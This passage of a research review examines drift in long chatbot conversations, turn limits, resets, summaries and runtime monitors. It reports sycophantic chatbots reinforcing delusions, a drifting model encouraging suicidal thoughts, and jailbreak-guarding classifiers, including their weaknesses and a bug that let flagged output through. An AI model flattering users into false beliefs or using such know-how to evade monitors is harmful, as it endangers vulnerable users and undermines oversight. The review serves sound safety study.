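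The same doubt applies to a result about chatbots in *Time-To-Inconsistency*. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) took questions that nine models had answered correctly, challenged the answers up to eight times, and recorded the turn at which each model first changed its answer. An abrupt change between one message and the next sharply raised the hazard. But a large total amount of change over the conversation was associated with a *lower* hazard, which they attributed to the models adapting. Another possible explanation is that the models were less likely to give in from the start in the conversations that lasted long enough to accumulate that much change. For a turn limit, the useful comparison is the same conversation with and without a reset, and researchers have begun to run such experiments.

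### What a reset leaves behind

The calculations so far assume that each reset removes all effects of earlier turns. To allow for carry-over, suppose that each turn in an earlier session counts as a fraction *c* of a turn in the current one. With *c* = 0.5, the student's second 10-turn session starts as if five turns had already passed, and her third as if ten had. The rising-hazard example then gives the following results.

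| Carry-over *c* | Chance of a failure in 60 turns, sessions of 10 |
|---|---|
| 0 (perfect reset) | 6% |
| 0.25 | 13% |
| 0.5 | 19% |
| 0.75 | 25% |
| 1 (reset does nothing) | 31% |

Half the carry-over costs about half the benefit, while the student still puts up with all five interruptions.

Some carry-over is deliberate. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes a coding agent that ran on its own for tens of hours. Even with its context summarised, the agent did less after a few hours and often fell into idle loops. Resetting it every hour helped. Five minutes before each reset, the software prompted the agent to update its memory files. The next session could read these files, which carried over the agent's work and any mistakes in it.

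Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, modelled an agent whose failed attempts stay in its context and make later ones more likely to fail. The evidence comes from Verdent, a coding agent that solved 76.1 percent of a set of programming problems on the first try and 81.2 percent within three. Three independent tries would have solved 98.6 percent. Yang explains the gap by assuming that a try made after a failure succeeds only 11.3 percent of the time, and concludes that clearing the context before each retry works better.

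That conclusion is correct within the model, although the printed proof reverses an inequality. But it follows almost directly from the assumption that leftover failures do harm, and the data support it only weakly. Yang calculated the 11.3 percent from the result it is used to explain, so the close fit was guaranteed. Repeated tries can also fall short because some problems are just hard. Another agent, USEagent, started afresh on every try and went from 33.2 percent on the first to 49.5 percent within five, whereas independent tries would have reached 86.7 percent. It fell even further short despite having no old failures in its context.

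Agents and their files are only part of the problem for a chatbot, because the user remembers the conversation too.

### Delusional spirals in ideal reasoners

Some people become dangerously confident in outlandish beliefs after long chatbot conversations, which researchers call *delusional spiraling*. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, asked whether this could happen to someone who reasons perfectly. They simulated a user who follows Bayes' rule, the formula for how much evidence should change a belief.

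The user starts out undecided between a true claim and a false one, for instance that vaccines are safe or that they are dangerous. Each round has four steps:

1. She voices an opinion, picked at random according to her current belief. If she thinks the false claim 70 percent likely, she voices it 70 percent of the time.
2. The chatbot looks up two facts, each with a 60 percent chance of pointing towards the truth.
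3. It reports one. With probability π it is sycophantic and reports whatever best supports the opinion she just voiced, making it up if necessary. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it honestly.
4. She updates her belief, taking the chatbot to be impartial.

Each report multiplies her odds for the side it supports by 1.5 (60 percent over 40 percent). Chandra and colleagues count a spiral as catastrophic if she becomes 99 percent sure of the false claim, which takes 12 more reports for the claim than against it. They ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each of eleven values of π.

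With an impartial chatbot, catastrophic spirals almost never happened. They became more common as the rate of sycophancy, π, rose, and were significantly more common than with the impartial chatbot even when the chatbot was sycophantic only a tenth of the time. When it was always sycophantic, half of all users ended up certain of the falsehood and the other half certain of the truth, depending on which opinion they happened to voice first. A chatbot that made up facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion, did less damage. The spiral is driven by a feedback loop in which a small lean in the user's belief affects what she says, which affects what she hears.

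Chandra and colleagues then tried two remedies. Restricting the chatbot to true facts reduced spirals, but it could still cause them by choosing which facts to mention. Warning the user that the chatbot may be sycophantic helped more. The warned user estimates how sycophantic the chatbot is from its replies. She spiralled much less often, though still significantly more than the baseline for π between 0.1 and 0.5. At higher values of π, the flattery was so obvious that she stopped trusting the chatbot. With both remedies together, spirals stayed above the baseline from π = 0.2 upward. For the warned user, a sycophantic chatbot restricted to true facts was more dangerous than one that could lie, probably because selective truths are harder to spot.

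These simulations model an idealised person, and Chandra and colleagues picked most of the settings by hand. The results show that the mechanism can work on a careful reasoner, but not how often it works on real people.

Chandra and colleagues didn't simulate a turn limit, but their model implies that ten sessions of ten rounds would give exactly the same results as one session of a hundred. The chatbot in the model has no memory, so the only thing that builds up is the user's belief, and a reset doesn't change that. In the carry-over table, *c* is 1. If a reset made her undecided again, a 10-turn limit would rule out catastrophic spirals, because ten reports can take an undecided user to at most 98.3 percent confidence.

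Two other pieces of work suggest that this is too pessimistic. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) models a belief that tends to drift back to where it started unless the chatbot reinforces it strongly enough. Above a threshold of reinforcement, a false belief sustains itself until strong and genuine outside evidence dislodges it. But the equations imply that the belief should fade if the chatbot is removed, so a night's break might help where an instant restart wouldn't. The model is purely theoretical, and nobody has measured how fast such beliefs fade.

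The other is based on real conversations. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, analysed 390,447 messages from 19 people, found through media contacts and a support group for people who felt harmed by chatbots. They estimated how much each side's delusional messages made later ones more likely. The largest accumulated influence was the chatbot's on itself. On average, its earlier messages roughly tripled the odds that its next one would endorse a delusion. Users' earlier messages raised the odds for their own next message by about half. A reset that clears the chatbot's old messages should therefore remove the biggest influence, and *c* would be well below 1.

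However, the strongest immediate effect was that of the user's message on the chatbot's reply. If the student opens her new session by typing that nobody else understands her, she may bring back in one turn what the reset removed. Mehta and colleagues couldn't run an experiment, because inducing delusions would be unethical, and their method shows only which messages tend to come before which. The group of people they studied was also small and unusual.

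### False trips in a long chat

A runtime monitor doesn't interrupt every chat at a fixed turn, but it checks every turn, so small error rates add up. If it trips wrongly on 0.1 percent of harmless turns, the chance of at least one false trip in a harmless 100-turn chat is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5 percent. For the student's 60 turns, the chance is 5.8 percent. To keep false trips down to 1 percent of harmless 100-turn chats, the monitor would have to trip wrongly on no more than about one turn in 10,000.

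The calculation assumes that the errors are independent, and they probably aren't. A monitor that trips on one line about *Romeo and Juliet* is likely to trip on the next. If its mistakes came in bunches of ten, the same 0.1 percent would affect only about 1 percent of 100-turn chats. But the monitor would interrupt the same few people repeatedly, and they might well be those who write about death for work or school.

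### When harm is rare

Most of a good monitor's trips will still be false if what it detects is rare enough. Suppose that 1 chat in 1,000 is harmful, and that the monitor catches 90 percent of harmful chats and trips on 1 percent of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 chats, 100 are harmful, and the monitor catches 90 of them. It also trips on 999 of the 99,900 harmless chats. That makes 1,089 trips, of which 90, or about 8 percent, are correct.

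OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) has the best public figures on how rare such conversations are. It estimates the share of weekly users, and of messages, that show possible signs of three kinds of trouble. The last two columns below show the results of applying an illustrative monitor, with 90 percent detection and 1 percent false trips, to users and to messages, respectively.

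| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Correct trips, by user | Correct trips, by message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 6% | 1% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% | 12% | 4% |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 0.03% | 12% | 3% |

Neither column gives operators the rate they need, because turn limits and forced endings act on chats, and OpenAI counted users and messages. If every user had ten chats in a week and only one of each at-risk user's ten showed signs of suicidal planning, 0.015 percent of chats would show those signs and 1.3 percent of trips would be correct. The figures also describe the user's state, whereas a monitor that looks for drift has to find bad replies, which may be rarer or more common.

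OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its definitions and methods develop and its users' behaviour changes. A footnote compares the detection problem to testing for a rare disease. If the disease affects one person in 10,000, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI's estimates rely on this kind of detection, so they are subject to the same error.

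An operator can reduce the share of trips that are false by using the monitor where harmful chats are more common. If 1 in 50 of the chats that reach turn 60 were harmful, the same monitor would be right in about 65 percent of its trips. The evidence on how much more dangerous very long chats are comes largely from case reports.

### Setting the threshold

A monitor may still be acceptable if 92 percent of its trips are false, depending on how much harm false trips and missed problems do. Doctors follow up many screening results that turn out to be nothing, because a second test does far less harm than a missed cancer.

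Let *p* be the probability that a chat is harmful, given the monitor's score. A false trip costs *F*, a harmful chat left alone costs *M*, and tripping prevents a fraction *e* of that harm. Tripping is worth it when *p* × *e* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which means when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *eM*).

Suppose an undisturbed harmful chat costs 100 units. A hard interrupt prevents 80 percent of the harm, but costs 10 units when it hits a harmless chat. A reminder that the user can dismiss prevents only 30 percent and costs 1 unit. The formula then justifies the hard interrupt when *p* is above 11 percent, and the reminder when it is above 3 percent. A soft interrupt can have the lower threshold even though it works less well, because being wrong is so much cheaper. (It does have to work at least a little. If everyone dismisses the reminder, *e* is zero and no threshold justifies it.)

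When both the reminder and the hard interrupt are available, the operator should do nothing below 3 percent, show the reminder between 3 and about 15 percent, and end the session only above that. The hard interrupt's threshold rises from 11 to 15 percent because ending the session now has to be better than showing the reminder, which already does some good.

A monitor whose trips are right 8 percent of the time would thus be accurate enough, on average, to trigger a reminder but not to end a session. That average slightly overstates the risk from chats that barely cross the threshold, which are less likely to be harmful than the typical chat that trips the monitor.

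The least certain number here is *e* for a hard interrupt. It may be high when the chatbot's own replies cause the harm. But if cutting off a distressed student leaves her worse off, *e* is negative, and no score would justify the interrupt without offering her another source of help.

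## Experiments on drift and on what a restart repairs

To test whether earlier turns in a conversation do harm, researchers can give a model the same message with and without them. These experiments have mostly found that a model's own earlier replies can make its next reply worse. The results are much more mixed on whether the damage keeps growing with each turn, as it would have to for a turn limit to help.

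### Requests revealed one piece at a time

The best-known experiment is by Laban and Hayashi (2025). *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* took 600 tasks, each written as a single message, and split them into small pieces. In one task, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out when he will have 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Each later message adds one fact, such as how fast he works or how fast the snowballs melt. A cheap model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user and chose which fact to mention next.

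"LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation" tested 15 models, from small open ones to Gemini 2.5 Pro, on six kinds of task, including arithmetic, code and database queries. Each model tried each task ten times per condition, producing more than 200,000 conversations in total. Scores were on average 39 percent lower when the request arrived in pieces over several turns than when it arrived whole. When the models got all the pieces in one message, as a bulleted list, they kept 95 percent of the score they had with the whole request. Most of the drop therefore came from spreading the request over several turns, not from rewording it.

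The repeated runs also separate ability from consistency. *Aptitude* is a model's score in its best runs (the 90th percentile), and *unreliability* is the gap between its 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by an average of 16 percent, while unreliability rose by 112 percent. On the same task, a model's good and bad runs were typically 50 points apart. The models could mostly still solve the problems, but much less consistently.

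Laban and Hayashi trace this to models answering too early. The models fill gaps in the request with guesses, then keep relying on those guesses after the user supplies the facts. For example, a model that assumes no snowballs melt will calculate that Jay needs three hours, and it may keep that answer after the user mentions the melting, even though the correct answer is now five.

In a smaller test that is more relevant to turn limits, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were given 31 tasks split into two to eight pieces. Both models became unreliable with just two pieces, and splitting the tasks further made little difference. If the unreliability appears at the second turn, a turn limit can prevent it only by allowing a single turn.

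The experiment also tried restating the request, on four of the six kinds of task.

| What the model received | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The original request in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces in one message, in a new session | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| The pieces over several turns | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| The same, with each message repeating the earlier pieces | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| The same, with all the pieces repeated in a final message | 66.5 | 76.6 |

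Comparing the second and last rows comes close to measuring what a restart repairs. In both, the latest message contains the whole request, and the main difference is whether the old conversation is still above it. Restating the request recovered about half of the lost score in the old session and more than 90 percent in a new one.

A restart works this well only if the user can restate everything, which the simulated user always could. A student who has spent 25 turns discovering what confuses her about quadratic equations might not be able to write it all down.

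### Vague users or polluted contexts

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, accept this result but explain it differently. They argue that guessing early is sensible for a model that has learned to be helpful, and that the problem is that models misread what users mean. The simulated users never object to a wrong guess and just add the next fact, which a model may take as agreement. A more capable model would make the same mistake, and GPT-5.2 fell from above 90 percent to 48.5 percent on their version of the test.

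Their remedy is a second model, a mediator, that reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete request for the chatbot to answer. This raised GPT-5.2's score to 72.6 percent and GPT-4o-mini's from 53.6 to 73.9 percent. An ordinary summary of the conversation raised GPT-4o-mini's score only to 54.7 percent.

The mediator changes two things at once, so its success doesn't settle the argument. It clarifies the request and stops the chatbot from reading its own earlier replies. One rule that Liu and colleagues' system derived from its examples was to ignore what the AI had written. By the last turn of these tasks, the conversation contains every fact the model needs, and models that receive the same facts together do well.

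*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) tested how a chatbot's earlier replies affect its next one. Four models, including GPT-5.2, wrote the next reply in real conversations, mostly about subjects such as coding, maths and writing, with different amounts of the history, and GPT-5 judged the results. Blanking out all the chatbot's past replies lowered quality modestly, while cutting each one to a single sentence often gave better results than keeping it whole. Deleting the entire history made replies much worse, even though 36.4 percent of the later user messages made sense on their own.

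They call the problem *context pollution*. In one of their examples, a user had code for one way of grouping data and asked for code for another. The model copied a setting from the old code that broke the new code. Another model, used as a classifier, found pollution in 14 percent of GPT-5.2's replies and in 39 percent of conversations.

To test whether length alone caused the pollution, Huang and colleagues replaced the past replies with equally long filler, such as passages from Wikipedia. All 96 polluted replies that they re-ran came out clean. This result was partly guaranteed, since a model can't repeat a false fact that is no longer in its context. Still, it fits Mehta and colleagues' finding that a chatbot's own earlier messages do the most to keep a delusional conversation going.

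Pollution also seems unevenly spread. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) reports an experiment that deleted 111 passages, one at a time, from 30 conversations and re-ran the final turn. The average passage made almost no difference, but a minority did real damage. One bad reply at turn 6 could therefore matter more than fifty ordinary ones after it, which is a problem for safeguards that only count turns.

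### Personas and instructions over longer sessions

Most of these tasks end within about eight turns. In 2024, Li and colleagues found that the chatbots they tested drifted from their instructions within that many turns, and researchers have since run experiments on what happens after that.

*Drift No More?* had three open models play customers of an online shop or an airline, each with a goal to pursue. At every turn it measured how far the model's predictions for the next word diverged from those of GPT-4.1, which had read the same conversation. It describes this divergence, *D*, as

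*D*(*t* + 1) = *D*(*t*) + *g*(*D*(*t*)) + noise − *δ*(*t*),

where *g* is the model's tendency to move away from its goal or back towards it, and *δ* is the effect of a reminder. If *g* pulls the model back when *D* is large, the divergence settles at a steady level instead of growing forever. Over about ten turns it did roughly that. Reminders of the goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered the estimated level for the smallest Llama model from 20.4 to 17.6.

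A reply that differs from GPT-4.1's isn't necessarily worse, though, and ten turns provide little evidence about behavior at turn 60. The estimate also relies on large divergences tending to shrink at the next turn. Random variation alone would cause some of this shrinkage, because an unusually high reading is likely to be followed by a more ordinary one.

Leins and colleagues found no such levelling off. In 1,200 conversations of 28 messages each, they had four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play students with ADHD telling a friend about their school day. After every four messages, a panel of models rated the student's symptoms on a clinical questionnaire with a maximum score of 54. Without intervention, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6 and was still falling at the end.

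The difference may arise because a model playing a customer who wants to change a flight keeps hearing about the flight, while nothing in a chat about school reminds the model which symptoms to show. If so, a tutoring chatbot should drift less while working through equations than during a long talk about a student's parents. But both experiments tested models playing humans, so the results may not apply to a tutor.

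The longest sessions come from *CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which collected 57 real sessions with AI agents, mostly for coding, with up to 2,484 user turns. To test a session without disturbing it, the researchers copied it up to some point, asked the copy an unrelated question and then threw the copy away. For example, when asked about its favourite programming language in a fresh chat, a model would typically answer that it has no preferences, but after hours of coding it might name Python. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it matched the usual assistant manner. The researchers compared these answers with the tested model's answers after equally long meaningless text.

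On one session of 1,242 turns, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real conversation. Across all 57 sessions, tested mainly on one model, the drift was present a tenth of the way through and then declined slightly. Shuffled sessions and sessions about unrelated work had a similar effect. Reading real work of any kind seems to change the model's manner early on, and further turns add little, so these results are poor support for a turn limit.

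The size of the effect is uncertain. Five models judged the full set, and their results differed on whether the average drift was above or below zero. Differences between the tested models were more consistent. In a September 2026 extension, Claude Opus 5 drifted by 1.2 points and GPT-6 hardly at all. How much a preference for Python matters is also debatable, although some older Claude models in the same study also broke simple formatting instructions.

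### Safety from one turn to the next

Tests of safety behaviour show steeper changes. *TAF-MED* (2026) covers 4,000 short conversations in which a user who intends to self-treat asks for medical guidance. The models gave unsafe guidance in 26.4 percent of first replies, 63.0 percent of second replies and 53.1 percent of third replies. Of the conversations that began safely, 61.4 percent later turned unsafe, so a test of first replies alone would have missed most of the failures.

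But the user's second message also differed in kind from the first. Among conversations that began safely, the second reply was unsafe 79.9 percent of the time when the user compared themselves with other people, and 21.5 percent when the user asked about obtaining a drug. The turn number is the same, so what the user wrote must explain much of the difference. Lu and colleagues had found the same for persona drift.

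Prolonged pressure makes models less safe. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), nearly all replies to a persistent hostile user were safe at the start, but only about 45 percent were safe by the eleventh turn. A 30-turn limit would take effect long after most of that decline.

### Clearing the context

*Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) gives the most direct comparison of remedies. A user asks a multiple-choice question, such as whether toads are frogs, and insists more and more strongly on a wrong answer. The experiment then tries a remedy and compares the model's answer with the one it gives in a clean context. Seven small open models and two sets of questions gave fourteen combinations to test.

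| Remedy | Combinations restored, out of 14 |
|---|---|
| The user asks the model to ignore the earlier pressure | 2 |
| The user admits the claim was wrong | 2 |
| A system message warns the model about the pressure | 2 |
| The model checks its own answer | 3 |
| A neutral summary replaces the conversation | 11 |
| A restatement of the task's facts replaces the conversation | 12 |
| The app deletes the pressure, or the whole conversation | 14 |

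Neutral conversations had almost no effect, so length was not the cause. In the five worst-affected combinations, the wrong answer was 46 percentage points more likely than in a clean context. Removing the most forceful message reduced the gap to 41 points, and removing the moderately forceful ones too reduced it to 28. The gap reached zero only when all the pressure was removed.

Deleting the conversation was almost guaranteed to earn a perfect score, because the model then reads nearly the same text as in the clean comparison. The test also can't measure what a reset loses, because each question stands alone and the deleted conversation contained nothing the model needed.

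*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* includes a test in which a customer-service agent has to find out why a phone isn't working by running a series of checks. With the full history, three models solved between 68 and 79 percent of cases. When the app removed the agent's own messages, which held the results of its checks, none of them solved any. The agent kept repeating the same checks until it ran out of steps.

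An app can avoid some of this loss by returning to a saved point instead of the beginning. Chickmagalur Nanjundappa and Maaheshwari (2025), in *Context Branching for LLM Conversations*, tested this on 30 programming conversations that went off on a tangent. Returning to a copy saved before the tangent cut the context from 31 messages to 13, but improved the quality of replies by only 2.5 percent. Someone also has to identify a point where the conversation was still sound, which may be hard when the drift is slow.

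### Summaries

Experiments disagree about whether a summary works, though it should keep what is useful and drop the rest. Summaries restored 11 of Shnaidman's 14 combinations, and one-sentence summaries did well for Huang and colleagues, but summaries barely helped in Liu and colleagues' test. Ding and colleagues examined 169 cases in which a coding app had automatically replaced older messages with a summary, and found that drift changed by a negligible 0.03 points on average.

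The likely explanation is what each summary left out. Shnaidman's summaries deliberately dropped the user's insistence on the wrong answer and included an instruction to treat no user claim as verified, whereas a faithful summary keeps the mistake. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* tested faithful summaries on 107 database tasks. A small version of GPT-5.4 got 56.1 percent right with the full conversation and 53.3 percent with faithful summaries. None of 340 such summaries identified an error by the chatbot.

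The same work had more success when a second model wrote down the user's request from the user's messages alone, and only then checked the chatbot's replies against it. When the chatbot continued from this rewritten request, it got 75.7 percent right. In a small test on maths problems, the second model's notes raised accuracy from 60 to 80 percent when it wrote down the request before seeing the replies. Accuracy fell to 40 percent when it saw the replies first, because it picked up the chatbot's mistakes. Telling it to disregard the replies didn't solve the problem.

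These two successful methods rest on opposite assumptions about who is at fault. Shnaidman's summaries are based on distrust of the user, while the rebuilt request treats the user's messages as the truth. The second assumption suits a database query, where the user is the authority on what she wants. But when a student has come to believe that nobody else understands her, her own messages contain that belief as well as the chatbot's, and a summary of her side would carry it into the new session. None of these experiments tested a summary of that kind of conversation.

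### Reminders and corrections inside the model

A reminder is the least disruptive intervention, because it leaves the conversation intact and the user may never notice it, but its effects are modest. In Leins and colleagues' experiment, a two-sentence reminder to stay in character slowed the decline by 22 to 27 percent, and repeating the full character description slowed it by 35 to 38 percent. The benefit soon wore off. When reminders came on a fixed schedule, scores stayed roughly level across each stretch with a reminder and dropped by about five points across each stretch without one.

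They also tested whether it helps to wait for signs of drift before intervening. Overall, waiting made no difference, and the reminders triggered by drift came at least as often as the scheduled ones. A more specific message did help. When a monitor named the behaviours that had faded and explained how to bring them back, the decline slowed by 87 percent. That figure probably overstates the benefit, because the monitor used the same questionnaire that the researchers used to score the result.

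Ding and colleagues report an even stronger effect from inserting a single exchange of about 78 tokens. The exchange states that the model is an AI assistant without preferences or opinions about the user, and gives an example of a correctly formatted answer. Almost every model scored near the maximum afterwards. But the test questions are about preferences and opinions, so the exchange largely supplies the answers. It also raised the scores of models that had barely drifted, and on new formatting tasks it worked no better than a similar exchange that didn't mention the assistant's character. The exchange may simply make models more likely to follow instructions for a while.

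Reminders can also depend on what the user writes. In *AI Psychosis* (2026), software scored how delusional the user's latest message sounded and gave the chatbot the score along with the message. This slowed the rise in delusional language over the conversation, and in some cases reversed it.

A reminder seems to work best when it brings in new information. Shnaidman left all the pressure in place but added a trusted statement of the facts, and accuracy rose from 37 to 93 percent. However, the statement came from the answer key, which a chatbot doesn't have when it talks to someone about her family.

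Drift can also be corrected inside the model, by changing its computation rather than the text. Lu and colleagues recorded the internal activity of three open models as the models answered without an assigned character and as they played 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts. The average difference between the two sets of recordings gives a direction called the assistant axis. As a model writes, software measures how far its activity lies along this direction. If the activity leaves the normal range, the software moves it back to the nearest edge, a method they call *activation capping*.

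In one test, a simulated user in distress talked to Llama 3.3 70B, which gradually moved away from its assistant character and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. With capping, the model responded more safely. Lu and colleagues report that capping reduced harmful and bizarre replies in general without making the models less capable.

Unlike a reset, capping keeps the whole conversation and doesn't interrupt the user. But only a company with access to a model's internals can use it, so a tutoring company that rents its model from a developer would have to ask the developer to apply it. Capping could also interfere when a user wants the chatbot to play a ghost. It corrects the model's character but not its factual errors. With capping, a model that has been answering as if no snowballs melt would presumably keep a professional tone but continue to make the same error.

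Li and colleagues proposed a different internal correction in 2024. As Leins and colleagues describe it, the method reserves a minimum share of the model's attention for the system prompt, however long the conversation gets. That would address fading instructions but wouldn't remove an earlier mistake.

### What simulated users can and cannot show

Nearly all these experiments used scripts or models in place of people, so researchers could run the same conversation thousands of times, changing one thing at a time. They could never do this with a person in distress. The results are good evidence of how a model responds to a given text, but not of how often such conversations occur.

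It is unclear whether the results understate or overstate the problem. Laban and Hayashi think their results understate it, because their simulated users never went off topic and always supplied every fact in the end. Liu and colleagues' criticism suggests the results overstate it, since real users often object when a chatbot guesses wrong.

Simulated users can also behave in ways no person would. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), one finally agreed to call a crisis line, then kept chatting with ChatGPT from the ambulance and the hospital. The study's conversations lasted 20 turns, and it acknowledges that many real sessions are far longer and that people may be tired and vulnerable after a day of chatting.

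Scripted conversations can make turn numbers look more important than they are. The simulated users in *Lost in Delusion* (2026) have 16 turns each and become more distressed over time, and their most dangerous messages always come in the last four turns. If a chatbot's replies got worse towards the end of such a conversation, the cause could be the messages, the length or both. To separate these effects, researchers would have to send the same dangerous message at turn 3 in some conversations and at turn 15 in others.

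None of these experiments tested a turn limit directly. A direct test would randomly assign people to a chatbot with or without a limit and count the problems over the whole evening, including in any new sessions they opened. In the closest experiments, the researchers or their software chose when to clear or rebuild the context, and the simulated user carried on as if nothing had happened. A student whose session closed at turn 30 would notice, and might paste in the old messages, explain herself again or give up.

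## Tests of monitors that watch a conversation or an agent's work

In several of the experiments on clearing a context, the researchers had planted the damaging messages themselves, so they knew where to find them. An operator has to find such messages in live conversations, and runtime monitors are meant for this. How well a monitor detects drift depends heavily on how much text it reads at once.

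### How much a monitor reads

The simplest monitor scores each message on its own, which takes little compute but misses gradual change. Suppose the student and the tutoring chatbot are no longer discussing algebra by turn 48. A monitor scores each of the chatbot's replies from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful) and triggers at 0.5.

| Turn | The chatbot's reply, in short | Score | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
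| 48 | It makes sense that the arguing at home wears her out | 0.05 | 0 |
| 49 | She puts it more clearly than most adults could | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 50 | Her friends may not know what to say about this | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 51 | She can come here first whenever it gets bad | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| 52 | Nobody else understands her the way the chatbot does | 0.45 | 0.70 |

None of the replies reaches 0.5, so this monitor never trips. The running total comes from a method called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. It subtracts a normal level, here 0.1, from each score and adds up the results, but never lets the total fall below zero. A monitor that trips when the total passes 0.3 would act at turn 51, before the worst reply. Without the subtraction, the total would also pass 0.3 after sixteen algebra replies scoring 0.02 each, and the monitor would in effect be a turn limit.

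A monitor that keeps a running total of scores can also trip when nothing is wrong. A chatbot that comforts someone after a funeral, with one kind reply after another, might produce much the same scores as one that comes between a user and her friends.

Other monitors read the whole session at once or the model's *activations*, the internal numbers it uses to compute the next token. The model has already computed these, so reading them takes almost no extra computation, but like activation capping, it requires access to the model's internals.

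### Classifiers that halt a reply

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on classifiers that stop a reply partway through. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two classifiers that guard a chatbot against *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that try to get past a model's safeguards. The jailbreaks in this case seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One classifier reads the user's prompt. The other reads the reply as the model writes it and estimates, after every token, how likely the finished reply is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the software stops the reply.

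Testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking the prototype, and no single attack got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. But the prototype also refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Claude's website, far too much for a real product.

For an improved version aimed at chemical weapons, the researchers capped the increase in false alarms at half a percentage point on multi-turn WildChat conversations, with looser caps on two other sets of prompts. They then picked the thresholds that blocked the most attacks within those caps. The guarded model blocked 95 percent of a set of test attacks, against 14 percent without the classifiers. On 5,000 real conversations, its refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals.

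Detecting a harmful reply doesn't guarantee that the software stops it in time. During the prototype's trial, a bug let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier flagged a reply.

A reply in code words can also look innocent to a classifier that hasn't read the request. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore had one classifier read the request and the reply together. This made the system harder to beat but increased the computation it needed by half. Their final design needs much less computation because it works in two stages. A *probe*, a simple formula that turns the model's activations into a score, checks everything first. It averages over neighbouring tokens, so one odd word is unlikely to set it off. If the probe's score is high enough, a second classifier reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. In a month-long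 trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic, the probe sent about 5.5 percent of it to the second classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05 percent of queries.

| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Queries flagged | Serious weaknesses found per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system, separate classifiers for prompt and reply | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One classifier reading both together | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
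| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05 percent with the earlier 0.38 percent, but the table shows that their own version of the older system flagged only 0.073 percent, which suggests a smaller improvement. The security figures are based on small counts. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in the older system and 2, 5 and 1 in the others, so one more discovery in the final design would have moved it from first place to third.

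Some of the flagged queries may have been real attempts to get weapons information, so 0.05 percent is an upper limit on the false-alarm rate. That limit is still five times the rate of 1 in 10,000 at which a monitor would disturb only 1 percent of harmless 100-turn chats.

The probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes, and together they blocked more attacks than a pair of ordinary classifiers did. This supports Lundteigen's advice to combine sensors that use different technologies, so that they are less likely to fail from the same cause. Anthropic uses a similar two-stage check for hacking requests to Claude Opus 5, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.

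These results may not carry over to drift, however. Anthropic can specify which chemistry is off limits much more easily than it can write a rule against a model becoming too important to a lonely student. A false alarm that cuts off a reply mid-sentence is also likely to upset the student more than it would a chemist.

### Detecting a slow decline

Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, built a monitor for whole sessions. It tracks how far the conversation has moved from its starting point, how much sensitive information has accumulated, and whether the chatbot is refusing less often. A small trained model turns these signals into one score.

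They trained and tested it on artificial eight-turn conversations, pairing harmful ones with harmless ones of the same length on the same topic. Equal length prevents a program from telling them apart by counting turns. In CoSafe, an older collection, counting turns would give a perfect score because every harmful conversation has three user turns and every harmless one has one.

On conversations written by people, the monitor scored a randomly chosen harmful conversation higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 92 percent of the time. Another classifier, Qwen3Guard, did so 99.7 percent of the time. But the harmful and harmless conversations came from different collections, so both programs may have partly learned to tell the collections apart.

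A monitor can rank conversations well and still raise too many false alarms. At a tutoring company with 1,000 harmless chats an evening, a monitor with a 10 percent false alarm rate would interrupt about 100 of them. Mishra and colleagues estimated their monitor's false alarm rate on public collections of chats, not on a company's own logs, so the rate in real use could be quite different.

Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, asked whether warning signs appear early enough to be useful. Three older models had to track things like a budget or warehouse stock for 100 turns, while a program checked their answers against the correct ones. Accuracy fell from about 60 percent in the first five turns to about 10 percent after turn 20. Replacing the history with a correct summary of the current state raised accuracy by 52 to 59 percentage points.

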